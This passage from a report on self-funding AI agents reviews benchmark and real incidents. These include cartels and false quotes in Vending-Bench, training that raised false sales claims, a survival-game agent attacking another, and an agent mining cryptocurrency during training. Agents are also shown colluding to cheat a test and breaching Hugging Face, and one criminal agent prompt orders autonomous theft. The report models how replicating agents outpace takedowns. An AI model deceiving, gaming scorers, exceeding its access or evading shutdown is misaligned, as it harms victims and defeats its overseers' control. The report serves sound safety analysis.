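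Andon Labs has run real businesses too, including seven vending machines that had made more than $14,000 in sales by the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company's Stockholm café took in $5,700 while spending more than $16,000, partly on 3,000 rubber gloves. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent in charge of a San Francisco shop had forgotten its own policy when it dismissed an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. These agents seem to have had trouble with memory rather than honesty.

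This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison with Vending-Bench is not fair. The first Project Vend agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is far weaker than the models that formed cartels. Its customers were Anthropic staff, who would probably have noticed and complained if it had cheated them. The instructions were gentler as well. Andon Labs told the café's agent to make a profit, but also to be friendly and easygoing. If agents behave better with instructions like that, operators can easily reduce misconduct, but an operator who only cares about money has little reason to do so.

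### Training a model to win customers

Training that rewards success can also make a model less honest, even if its instructions tell it to be truthful. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this by training two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win customers, votes or social media attention.

For the sales version, a model read a real product description from Amazon and wrote two sales pitches for it. Twenty simulated customers with different personalities, all played by GPT-4o-mini, said which pitch they preferred. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the pitch that the majority chose and the reasoning that led to it. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what the customers thought of each pitch.

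For example, the description of a Garmin watch case didn't mention its material, and neither did the model's pitch before training. After ordinary training, the model promised "high-quality materials". After text feedback, it made up a specific material and advertised soft, flexible silicone. The customers saw only the pitches and couldn't check them, so a made-up detail could win votes without any risk of losing them for being false.

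El and Zou then had GPT-4o check the messages for five kinds of bad behaviour. The table shows the share of messages that contained each kind, before and after training with text feedback.

| Behaviour | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| False claims in sales pitches | 0.9% to 1.3% | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% to 7.2% | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.7% to 29.9% | 23.0% to 25.0% |
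| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% to 4.8% | 7.8% to 5.5% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% to 1.9% | 1.0% to 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates went up. El and Zou emphasise the relative increases, which sound more dramatic. For example, they correctly report a 14% rise in deceptive marketing for Llama, but this amounts to about three more misleading pitches among 1,024. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled. The same training made Llama's posts more accurate.

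The training made some of the models more persuasive. Simulated customers preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the original's about 56% of the time, and when El and Zou tested real people, they preferred the trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, also about 56%. But Qwen's sales hardly improved, and its false claims still rose by 40% to 57%, depending on the training method, so the false claims don't seem to have helped it sell. They may have accompanied a more confident style of writing, much as wrong answers accompanied short ones in the market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues. Chance could also account for some of the rise, since there were only about nine misleading pitches before training.

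The pattern partly held when El and Zou described the simulated audience with facts such as age and income instead of biographies. False sales claims and populism still increased, by 18% and 19% on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The evidence that competition makes models less honest is therefore stronger for selling than for social media.

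This is the closest evidence for what might happen if developers trained agents on the money they earn. Real customers could penalize lies more heavily, because someone who gets a plastic watch case can ask for a refund and leave a bad review, or less heavily, if most never find out. Both models are very small by current standards. A developer who saw false claims rising could also train against them at the same time.

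### Seeking resources that nobody asked for

Vending-Bench can show that a model will use bad methods to get resources, but not that it seeks more than its task requires, which is the kind of resource-seeking that worries safety researchers. Its agents are told to make as much money as possible, so no amount is too much. The same limit applies to behaviour that looks like power-seeking. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 moved into wholesale without being told to, and offered its rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies.

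To test this, an experiment needs agents with a limited task or none at all. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave agents no task in most of their experiments. Masumori later led the OpenLife trial, in which agents had to keep themselves running on the real internet. The earlier study used a simulated grid of 30 by 30 squares. An agent spent two units of energy to move and one to stay put, gained 50 when it reached a food source, and died if its energy fell to zero. It could also share energy, spend 150 units to create another agent, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

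When food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced rapidly without being told to. Most did so soon after reaching the 150 units they needed, but a substantial minority first saved up far more. Once they had enough, GPT-4.1-mini agents stayed beside the food, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

This is some evidence of unrequested resource-seeking, but weaker than it sounds. The researchers described a world of food, death, reproduction and killing in the prompt, and asked the agent for its next action. An agent cooperating with them had little to do except gather food and reproduce. A person playing a board game with those rules would probably do the same.

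The best-known result comes from a harsher test, in which Masumori and Ikegami put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, in one case after sending it an apology. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50% of trials. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

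All these percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per model, so GPT-4o probably attacked in five of six. When the researchers added "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%, or one in six. If each rate comes from six trials and the added sentence had no effect, a gap this large would still appear about 8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept attacking as before.

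In another experiment, the agents were given the task of collecting treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when the researchers put poison in the way and warned that stepping on it would soon be fatal. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign of a survival instinct that can override a task. But an agent that expects to die on the way could also reasonably conclude that it will never bring back the treasure. The more capable models were less reluctant, and GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went ahead every time.

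The researchers suggest that models pick up survival habits from human writing, which is full of people trying to stay alive. This is plausible, and it would mean that resource-seeking can arise without harsh prompts or training on profit. But the study tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and the results varied so much between them that they are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

### Agents that suspect a test

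Both of Chopra's agents correctly concluded within a few turns that their world was simulated. This makes their behaviour harder to interpret, because an agent that invents an identity for a form it believes is fake may not invent one for a real form.

Chopra tried to fix this by telling another agent that it was operating in the real world and that its actions affected real organisations. The agent still grew suspicious and called the threat of death a "gamified framing". Chopra wonders whether safety training pushes agents to conclude that nothing is real, because that lets them finish an unsafe task without breaking their principles. A simpler explanation is that real employers rarely threaten an agent with death, so a prompt that does looks like a test.

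An agent that suspects it is in a simulation can behave worse than it would in a real business. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment to a customer "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". People lie in games like Diplomacy and poker without being dishonest at work, and some of the lies in Vending-Bench may be of that kind.

An agent may behave better when it thinks someone is watching. Opus 4.8 once considered whether it might be reported for collusion, noted that the rules didn't seem to forbid it, and went ahead. On other occasions it declined because collusion was "probably against the rules". Andon Labs concluded that fear of consequences, more than ethics, seemed to explain its refusals, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had talked about integrity. An agent that refuses mainly out of fear of consequences might collude more in a real market if it thought nobody would find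 out.

Suspicion can also change how much an agent earns. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, relays Andon Labs' account of Claude Fable 5.2, which finished twelfth in Vending-Bench 2. The model recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It took supplier bankruptcies for traps and customer complaints for exam questions. It placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices. The simulation does include suppliers who cheat, so some of its suspicions were correct, but they didn't help it trade.

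There is no simple way to correct for this bias, because it can go in either direction and differs between models. Studies that compare a model with itself are less affected. El and Zou gave each model the same kind of task before and after training, so any tendency it already had to treat the task as a test probably affected both results. Comparisons between two companies' models in Vending-Bench are more affected, because one model may be better at detecting tests.

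Suspicion may also explain why different tests of the same model give different results. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, it reported that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Andon Labs reported the cartels and false quotes five days later. Both findings could be accurate, since a model has different reasons to lie in an audit for deception than in a contest for profit.

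Petersson of Andon Labs disputes that misconduct is harmless if the model knows it is in a simulation. His main argument, according to TechFeed, is that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can do so reliably. Fable 5.2 was right that its complaining customers were part of a test, but an agent with the same habit could ignore a real customer who wanted a refund.

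Agents running real businesses have less reason to suspect that they are in a simulation. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has models invent online businesses and compete for real profit, though every business it listed in December had lost money, from $18 to $503. Researchers could run the same models with the same instructions there and in Vending-Bench, and count their lies in both. This would give some idea of how much the simulation affects lying.

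## Have agents taken money or compute without permission?

AI agents have taken real computing power or private data without permission in at least two incidents, and criminals have written instructions for another agent to do the same for them. These cases are better evidence of what agents do on real machines than simulated shops are, but outside investigators have read and reported on the agents' reasoning in only one of them.

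### Mining during training

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, a fairly small AI model for coding agents that its Chinese developers trained on Alibaba Cloud. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Most of the tasks were programming jobs, such as fixing a bug, and automated tests checked the results.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected a burst of security violations from the training servers, including probing of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. Mining means doing calculations for a cryptocurrency network in return for coins, so it turns compute into money without needing customers.

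The developers first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. They compared the firewall's timestamps with their own records and found that the suspicious traffic matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. They concluded that the agent had diverted some of the training processors to mining. It had also opened a connection to an outside computer that could have given someone remote access. The task prompts had asked for neither action, and neither was needed to finish the tasks.

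It is still unclear why the agent did this. The developers call the behaviours "instrumental side effects" of training, but the two words suggest different explanations. Instrumental behaviour helps an agent reach its goal, while a side effect is something the agent wasn't aiming at. Coins would not obviously help an agent pass software tests. The agent may have picked up the habit from its training material, which drew on more than 20,000 code repositories and on commands from developer forums. It may also have unknowingly run someone else's code that contained a miner, as human programmers sometimes do. The developers found that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic, which makes an outside attacker less likely but doesn't rule out a hidden miner.

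The developers' description of the incident includes no transcript, wallet address or amount mined. The wallet address would probably help most, because it would suggest the agent was seeking money if the agent had created the wallet, or a hidden miner if the address was already known from malware. The developers responded by building tasks that tempt an agent to break rules and adding safe solutions to those tasks to the training data.

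### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while they were supposed to be taking a test. The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions said that any other approach would fail. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into this way.

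METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. Its three investigators, one of them from the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Some of the agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave each other messages on a shared server. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents had a cheat for the whole test within four hours.

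The agents could have submitted the flags and passed. But they had read a paper about the test and expected a scorer to check their transcripts for how they got each flag. OpenAI had set up no such check. The agents spent the next few days trying to fool the scorer they expected, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how it worked.

#### What they took and who stopped them

The agents used working Hugging Face credentials they had found exposed on the internet, then copied private datasets, database records and code. They also took over a cloud machine that another organisation had rented from the company Modal. This was the clearest case of taking compute, although they wanted the machine mainly for its freer internet access and as a base for the attack.

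OpenAI had some warning on 4 July, when earlier agents made so many requests to the shared server that it failed. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests and replaced the server, which erased the messages on it. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next day new agents were leaving each other messages again.

On 13 July, Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents and contacted Modal to get them off the rented machine. Many had already stopped early on 12 July. METR thinks some outside process ended their runs, but doesn't know what it was.

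#### What remains disputed

Early reports gave a different motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* relayed OpenAI's statement that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR's explanation seems more likely, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. The estimated number of agents also rose. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had previously thought only one or two were involved.

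OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident primarily to an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. METR's estimate that about 95% of the agents ran on the prototype supports this. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the behaviour was not unique to the prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol is available to the public, though OpenAI had switched off its cybersecurity filters for the test.

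Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the agents came to behave like this. METR agreed not to investigate the training, and OpenAI redacted some details of how it trained and used the prototype. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated requests on the message board as instructions. METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

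#### No attempt to survive

Ball points out in Hyperdimensional that the agents did not copy their weights or try to get replacement compute, as they might have if they had wanted to survive a shutdown. The machine rented from Modal doesn't contradict this, because the agents used it for errands, not to run copies of themselves.

METR's findings fit Ball's point. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help other agents. The agent that started the main message board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. When Hugging Face cut off access, one agent considered making itself a new key for another service, then decided to wait. Agents that cared most about staying in operation would probably have behaved differently.

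This is only partly reassuring, because the agents had little reason to copy themselves. OpenAI was paying for their compute, and a copy running somewhere else would not have improved their scores. OpenAI also reports that agents broke further into its own systems between 13 and 19 July, a period that METR's investigation did not cover.

### A criminal agent that runs on other people's models

In the third case, people told the agent to steal. Researchers at the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. In the summer of 2026, attackers mistook it for a real one and sent it their agent's full instructions. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, reports that the instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The agent was to find targets, break in, steal passwords and install software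 that mines cryptocurrency.

The attackers' software looks for AI services left open to the internet or uses a stolen key to a paid service, so the victim pays for the model calls. The mining would run on other victims' machines. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a "Skynet" mode that told the model to keep finding targets and installing miners without asking permission. The instructions also cast the model as a companion devoted to its operator and treated any refusal as betrayal, which suggests the attackers expected some models to refuse.

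Theft makes it much easier for an agent to cover its running costs. Suppose a server costs $2 an hour to rent and mines 10 cents' worth of cryptocurrency an hour. An agent that rents the server loses $1.90 an hour, while one that breaks into it makes 10 cents. If the agent also steals its model calls, it can profit from very poor work.

Symantec learned of the campaign only because the attackers contacted its decoy. The decoy didn't carry out the instructions, so the researchers saw only a plan for theft. They could not tell how often real models obeyed or how much the attackers earned. A day later, a request from a different address contained a script for mining the cryptocurrency Monero, apparently on servers that run cameras. The decoy didn't run that script either. It logged more than 127,000 outside requests, but most were searches for open models and attempts to use stolen keys, so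 the total doesn't show how large this campaign was.

Some evidence suggests that other attackers do the same. Sysdig, another security company, reports that on 12 June 2026 an attacker used an exposed model to direct an automated hacking tool. It cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed installations of Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own computer. Symantec's researchers said that none of the techniques in their case was new, but that combining them in one agent lowers the skill an attacker needs.

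### Did the agents want the resources for themselves?

| | ROME | OpenAI's agents | The agent Symantec found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | Developers set programming tasks and nobody asked for mining | OpenAI set the test and the agents decided to cheat | The attackers, who asked for theft and mining |
| What were the resources for? | Unknown | Fooling the scorer | Presumably the attackers' profit |
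| Could it continue without its host? | No sign that it could | No, because the models ran on OpenAI's machines | Perhaps, by switching to another victim's model |

OpenAI's agents are the best evidence of resource-seeking. Each was told to work on only one weakness in one program, but they acquired credentials, private data, a rented machine and help from one another. One coordinating agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. This is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, because extra access and helpers would help with almost any way of cheating. The internal OpenAI model that took tokens from a cryptocurrency wallet in June was also trying to finish a job.

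But the agents don't seem to have valued the resources for their own sake. The coordinating agent was looking for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs in the test. When other agents found none, it seemed to stop pursuing the attack. An agent seeking as much access as possible would have had good reason to continue, but this one's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

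It is hard to say how strong the tendency was. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never joined the message board. But of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part in the attack, even though METR found that agents recognised it as unethical and outside their task. Their decisions were not independent, because nearly all the agents ran on the same model and they could read the same messages. A few persuasive messages may have recruited hundreds of them.

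Of the three agents, only ROME may have gathered resources that its task did not require. If getting the coins was its goal, it would be the most worrying case, but it is also the case with the least published evidence about the agent's goals. The agent that Symantec found is not evidence of what agents seek without instructions, because its operators asked for everything it was meant to take. It does show that an agent can be dangerous in this way without a tendency to seek resources on its own.

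There is no published evidence that any of these agents set up a working copy of itself elsewhere. The attackers' agent depends least on a single host because its instructions can run on any model that accepts them, so if one victim blocks access to a model, the software can look for another. It still depends on the attackers' own tools, though, and they could presumably stop it at any time.

Three well-known incidents can't show how common such behaviour is. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases, across all the major AI companies, in which agents acted against their developers' or users' intentions, and that METR wants companies to log such cases systematically. To measure resource-seeking, the logs would also have to record how many agents had the chance to take money or compute and didn't.

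## Why would control of money and labour raise the stakes?

An agent does not need money to do serious harm. OpenAI's agents broke into another company without earning any. But money and hired help would add risks. A mistake can cost money, and the agent may keep running after its operator has forgotten about it. It might also pay for copies of itself, and the people it harms may be unable to find anyone responsible.

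### A mistake becomes a purchase or a contract

Bad advice from a chatbot does harm only if a person acts on it, but an agent that controls money can act on a bad decision without going through a person. The agent in charge of Andon Labs' café bought 3,000 rubber gloves. If a chatbot had suggested that order, its user would probably have ignored it.

The damage an agent can do with money depends partly on whether anyone can reverse its payments. Banks can often reverse a card payment, but a cryptocurrency payment is usually final unless the recipient sends the money back. This finality makes agents that hold cryptocurrency attractive to thieves. Qu and colleagues warn that attackers could slip instructions into what an agent reads and trick it into transferring funds. An agent without a wallet might leak a password if tricked the same way, but it couldn't send money.

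A wallet also limits the loss, since an agent with $400 cannot spend $500, but the agent can still sign contracts for more than it has. Suppose the poster agent emails 50 people, offers each of them $25 to hand out flyers, and finds after they have done the work that it has only $200. It owes them $1,250, so it is $1,050 short. Escrow prevents this on freelance platforms because the client deposits the money before work starts, so the problem mostly arises when agents hire people elsewhere.

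Some overspending may be deliberate. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that when agents faced hard tasks, they "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to finish them or appear to have finished them. An agent that behaves this way and controls a budget could pay someone to get it past an obstacle its operator had intentionally put there.

Spending limits would prevent many of these losses, especially if a person also had to approve contracts. Control of money and labour therefore raises the stakes only modestly while the operator is paying attention.

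### The agent can outlast its operator's interest

Abandoned software usually stops when nobody pays for the server, but a self-funding agent pays for its own. Qu and colleagues call this "launch-and-detach".

Suppose the poster agent starts copying a living artist's work, and the artist complains. An operator who still reads the agent's email can switch it off that day. If the operator lost interest months ago, the artist has to persuade the hosting company, which may know only that the customer pays on time. The company is unlikely to notice the problem itself. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that an unsupervised agent looks like any other web app that calls a language model, as long as it does nothing obviously harmful or illegal.

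Some developers give up control on purpose. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes agents that keep their keys in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the cloud company's administrators cannot read or alter. It also describes smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that nobody can stop unless the author built in a way to stop them. By contrast, a developer who shares a wallet with an agent can still restrain the agent by withdrawing the money.

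An agent may not last long even if its deployers can't switch it off. According to Hu and Rong, even the people who deployed Spore.fun's agents could not terminate them unilaterally, yet all thirteen of the original agent's descendants stopped within months. When an agent runs on a sealed processor, the server bill still has to be paid, and the host can still turn off the machine, so the agent needs a copy somewhere else to survive a shutdown.

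### Income can pay for more copies

In the race that Qu and colleagues describe between new copies and takedowns, only copies that actually work count as new. If copies appear and disappear at constant rates, the number of copies after t days is:

N(t) = N₀ × e^((λ_spawn − λ_takedown) × t)

N₀ is the starting number of copies, λ_spawn is the daily rate at which each copy produces another, and λ_takedown is the daily rate at which defenders remove copies. The table shows a hypothetical population of 100 copies with a spawn rate of 10% a day.

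| Daily removal rate | Copies after 30 days | Copies after 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 182 | 3,660 |
| 10% | 100 | 100 |
| 12% | 55 | 3 |
| 20% | 5 | 0 |

A small difference in the removal rate decides whether the population grows or dies out. Defenders can't reliably tell which is happening from the number of copies they remove. At a removal rate of 8%, they remove about 329 copies in the first month, more than three times the starting population, yet the population still grows. At 12% it shrinks, but takes nearly eight months to fall to one copy.

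The spawn rate depends on how much money each copy has left after its running costs. If that surplus is $5 a day and a new copy costs $50 to set up, each copy can fund another every ten days, which gives the 10% rate. If competition reduces the surplus to $3 a day, the spawn rate falls to 6%, and even the weaker defenders, with a removal rate of 8%, would remove copies faster than they spawn. At the subsistence pay that Ball predicts for gig work, the surplus and the spawn rate would both be close to zero. Theft could be a bigger problem because it gives an agent a larger surplus for as long as the thefts succeed.

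The formula assumes that defenders remove copies at a steady rate, which may be unrealistic. If every copy uses the same company's model, that company could stop all of them in an afternoon. But if defenders miss one copy and then stop looking, that copy could grow back to 100 in about 46 days at the same spawn rate. *Personality Self-Replicators* gives the example of the malware Emotet. In 2021 law enforcement agencies from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests, and within a year it was spreading again. Human criminals ran Emotet, though, so its return is better evidence that people can rebuild a network than that agents could do so alone.

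An agent can also spend its surplus on labour. Hiring one person who can pass an identity check might be more useful to it than running another copy of itself that cannot. Qu and colleagues also object on ethical grounds, because such agents would use people to sustain and expand themselves when AI was supposed to improve human welfare. A worker who gets $25 for collecting a parcel may not care whether the client is an agent or a company with shareholders. The objection seems stronger if agents become major employers, since workers would then have fewer alternatives.

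### Responsibility becomes hard to trace

After the attack on Hugging Face, it was clear whom to sue. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in September. The group accuses the company of violating California's computer-access law and asks the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the case has no merit. At a Senate hearing the day after the group sued, Senator Josh Hawley said the principle for AI developers should be "if you break it, you pay for it."

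That principle requires someone to pay, but Hu and Rong argue that agents on decentralised systems spread responsibility among the people who design, host and fund them and those who govern the protocols they use. One of their examples is Truth Terminal, the chatbot with a cryptocurrency wallet, which Andy Ayrey created as a performance art experiment. It asked the investor Marc Andreessen for money and got $50,000 in Bitcoin. Supporters then launched a joke currency called GOAT, whose total value peaked at $1 billion.

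Suppose someone bought GOAT at the peak and lost their savings. Ayrey made the chatbot, but supporters launched the currency. The buyer might still have a claim against one of them, and Ayrey's identity is public. Qu and colleagues expect some developers to release agents anonymously, with wallets that only the agents control. As these agents revise their own methods and copy themselves, their behaviour may also drift so far from the original design that it becomes hard to trace a particular harm to the person who released them.

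Courts still look for a person or company behind the software. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability lawsuit to proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. Qu and colleagues consider giving agents a limited legal identity so that courts could fine them, but they warn that people might use it to avoid blame for harm their agents do. Calling an agent "rogue" might also help people avoid blame. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. Those issues surely include who released the agent and why.

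A lawful project could now end up with nobody in charge simply because its owner abandoned it. Untraceable harm is not new, since criminals have always tried to hide. An agent identifier, a checkable label that ties an agent to its operator, would help only if it led to someone who still responded.

### How much harm could such agents do?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* takes one of the most severe views. Citing a 2024 METR analysis, it argues that autonomous replication would let AI systems operate beyond human control. It considers the risk existential because copies could spread around the world, hide, and keep improving until people could no longer regain control.

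In September 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* also reported that models still could not reliably pass identity checks, set up copies that would keep running, or get past realistic security. GPT-5 could finish software tasks of a little over two hours about half the time, whereas the estimated threshold for autonomous replication was finishing tasks that take weeks.

Some of that gap has closed. According to METR's progress report for March to June 2026, agents can complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress is easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do. An agent trying to keep its copies running while people searched for them would need all three skills.

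For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its researchers examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. They concluded that agents plausibly could start a small one, but that it would not survive a determined effort by the company to shut it down. They expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

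These findings are old for such a fast-moving subject, and they predate the Hugging Face attack. They also concern agents running on a company's own machines, which the company can turn off. Agents spread across several hosts might be harder to stop, though they would have much less compute. The companies also had some influence over the report. Each could withdraw without explanation or redact information about itself, and METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

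An agent that escapes from a test may still be unable to survive outside it. *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control* is a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Its summary begins with disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, all in summer 2026, that agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity evaluations. Euronews covered the report in *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026). But Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes breaking out of a restricted environment, which has happened, from full escape, which he still considered hypothetical in October, though perhaps not far off.

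As of June, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. This is reassuring about agents acting on their own initiative, but people may release them deliberately. Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that he has met people, some quite well-resourced, who intend to do so. Some see it as performance art, and others are convinced that mere computation can never be unsafe. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that agents acting on their own initiative face barriers that deliberately released ones do not.

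#### Viruses or an ecosystem

*Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that agents that copy their text files will do about as much harm as computer viruses. They might run scams, send spam and use up other people's compute, and society would pay for the damage and for the defences. The paper doesn't present them as a likely threat to civilisation, and suggests they could even give people practice in dealing with more dangerous agents.

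The virus comparison covers only agents that buy their model calls from someone else, so it conflicts less with *The AI Risk Spectrum* than it seems to. The author considers a model that can steal its own weights and run them elsewhere much more dangerous, since it might also be able to take over. An agent that uses a freely downloadable model falls somewhere in between. It can take the weights with it without stealing them, but it is limited to a model that anyone else can also use.

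Ball compares the arrival of self-sovereign agents to the introduction of a new species into an ecosystem. Some would be predators or parasites, which might, for instance, search existing datasets for evidence of secret affairs that people would pay to keep quiet. Others might do useful work very cheaply because they need the income, much as plants produce oxygen for free. Laws and institutions would largely determine which kind becomes more common. Ball does not think human extinction is likely, but he thinks people could lose control if they do nothing.

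The comparison with plants is a little too comforting. People evolved to depend on oxygen that plants had long been producing, but nobody knows yet what agents would produce if left alone.

#### Buterin's objection to Automaton

Sigil Wen, who created Automaton, announced it as the birth of superintelligent life and the start of "Web 4.0", in which AI systems would act in the world rather than only give advice. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, replied that "this is wrong."

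According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*, Buterin's main concern was the "feedback distance" between humans and AI. The longer an agent acts without people correcting it, the further it can go in the wrong direction. If an agent does five jobs a day, a bad habit can affect about five customers when its operator checks every evening, but about 150 when the operator checks once a month. Any copies made in the meantime may have the same habit.

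A self-funding agent's customers can stop paying if they are dissatisfied, but this feedback reflects only the views of those who pay. An agent that earns money by sending advertising emails may satisfy its clients while thousands of recipients want it to stop. Lengthening the feedback distance therefore seems most dangerous when the people harmed by the agent's work are not the ones paying for it.

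Wen released Automaton's code openly. One reasonable argument for this is that researchers can study how such agents fail while they are still poor and easy to switch off. Ball thinks self-sovereign agents are inevitable, so he finds it plausible that more open models would help people defend themselves. But open code also helps people who want to release swarms of these agents. *Personality Self-Replicators* calls Automaton reckless and compares it to pouring gasoline on a fire.

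Buterin also doubted that such agents are really sovereign. An agent may control its wallet, but it often still depends on a central company for the model it runs on. If he is right, Wen's claims are exaggerated and the agents are easier to stop than their name suggests.

### Reasons to worry less

Money is probably the strongest limit on growth. Qu and colleagues cite a running cost of about a dollar an hour for agents on one recent model, or $24 a day for a copy that never stops. If the growing population in the table kept going for a year, it would reach about 148,000 copies and cost $3.6 million a day. The agents would have to find customers for all that work, and in the live trials customers were hard to find for even a handful of agents. Ball accepts that operating independently might not be very profitable, in which case there would be comparatively few self-sovereign agents.

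A larger population is also easier to notice. Defenders who ignore 100 quiet copies may investigate 10,000, so the removal rate should rise as the population grows. Keeping the number of agents small may therefore be fairly easy, while removing the last few may be much harder.

Hosts and model providers can cut off service too. *Personality Self-Replicators* argues that this would work well against an agent that uses an ordinary host and is visible on the open web, but less well against one that can change models, disguise its requests or run on a network of many people's computers. Some companies rent out powerful processors with little or no identity check, so an agent with money could probably find another host. Qu and colleagues conclude that central control affects how common such agents are but cannot prevent them from existing. This seems right, but how common they are matters a great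 deal. An agent that has to give up the best commercial models may also earn less, which would slow its copying.

Developers may not want to build agents that they can't control. Qu and colleagues reply that the greater danger to an agent's income is often a platform suspending its account, so an agent that depends on no single platform should earn more over time. But a developer can spread an agent across several platforms and still keep an off switch. Developers therefore have a reason to build agents that are hard for others to stop, but not to give up control themselves.

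Finally, an agent that has to earn its own money may be much weaker than one with a rich sponsor. Sami had $15 a day, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face had a leading AI company paying for their compute. A government or criminal gang that wants to use agents to hurt people can pay for them, and would probably get better results than it would from agents that spend most of their time looking for work. Self-funding would matter more after the sponsor gave up or went to prison, because the agents could carry on without the sponsor's money.

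Qu and colleagues argue that even rare agents could matter, since early malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and blockchains all looked marginal at first but had lasting effects. These examples are all successes, and many other technologies stayed marginal. Still, botnets show that software can cause trouble for years without taking over the world, and a few agents that pay their own bills could do the same.

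## What limits can developers and operators set?

An operator can prevent many of these problems with the kind of rules a company might set for a new employee with a company card. These rules work even if the agent isn't honest or sensible, as long as something other than the agent enforces them. Developers can add limits by training, testing and monitoring their models. But an operator who wants a self-funding agent can often avoid both kinds of limit.

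### Limits on spending and hiring

Suppose a café owner gives an agent $400 to design, print and sell posters for a concert. She could set seven limits:

| Limit | Example | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget that ends with the task | $400, with anything left returned after the concert | Spending that continues after the job is done |
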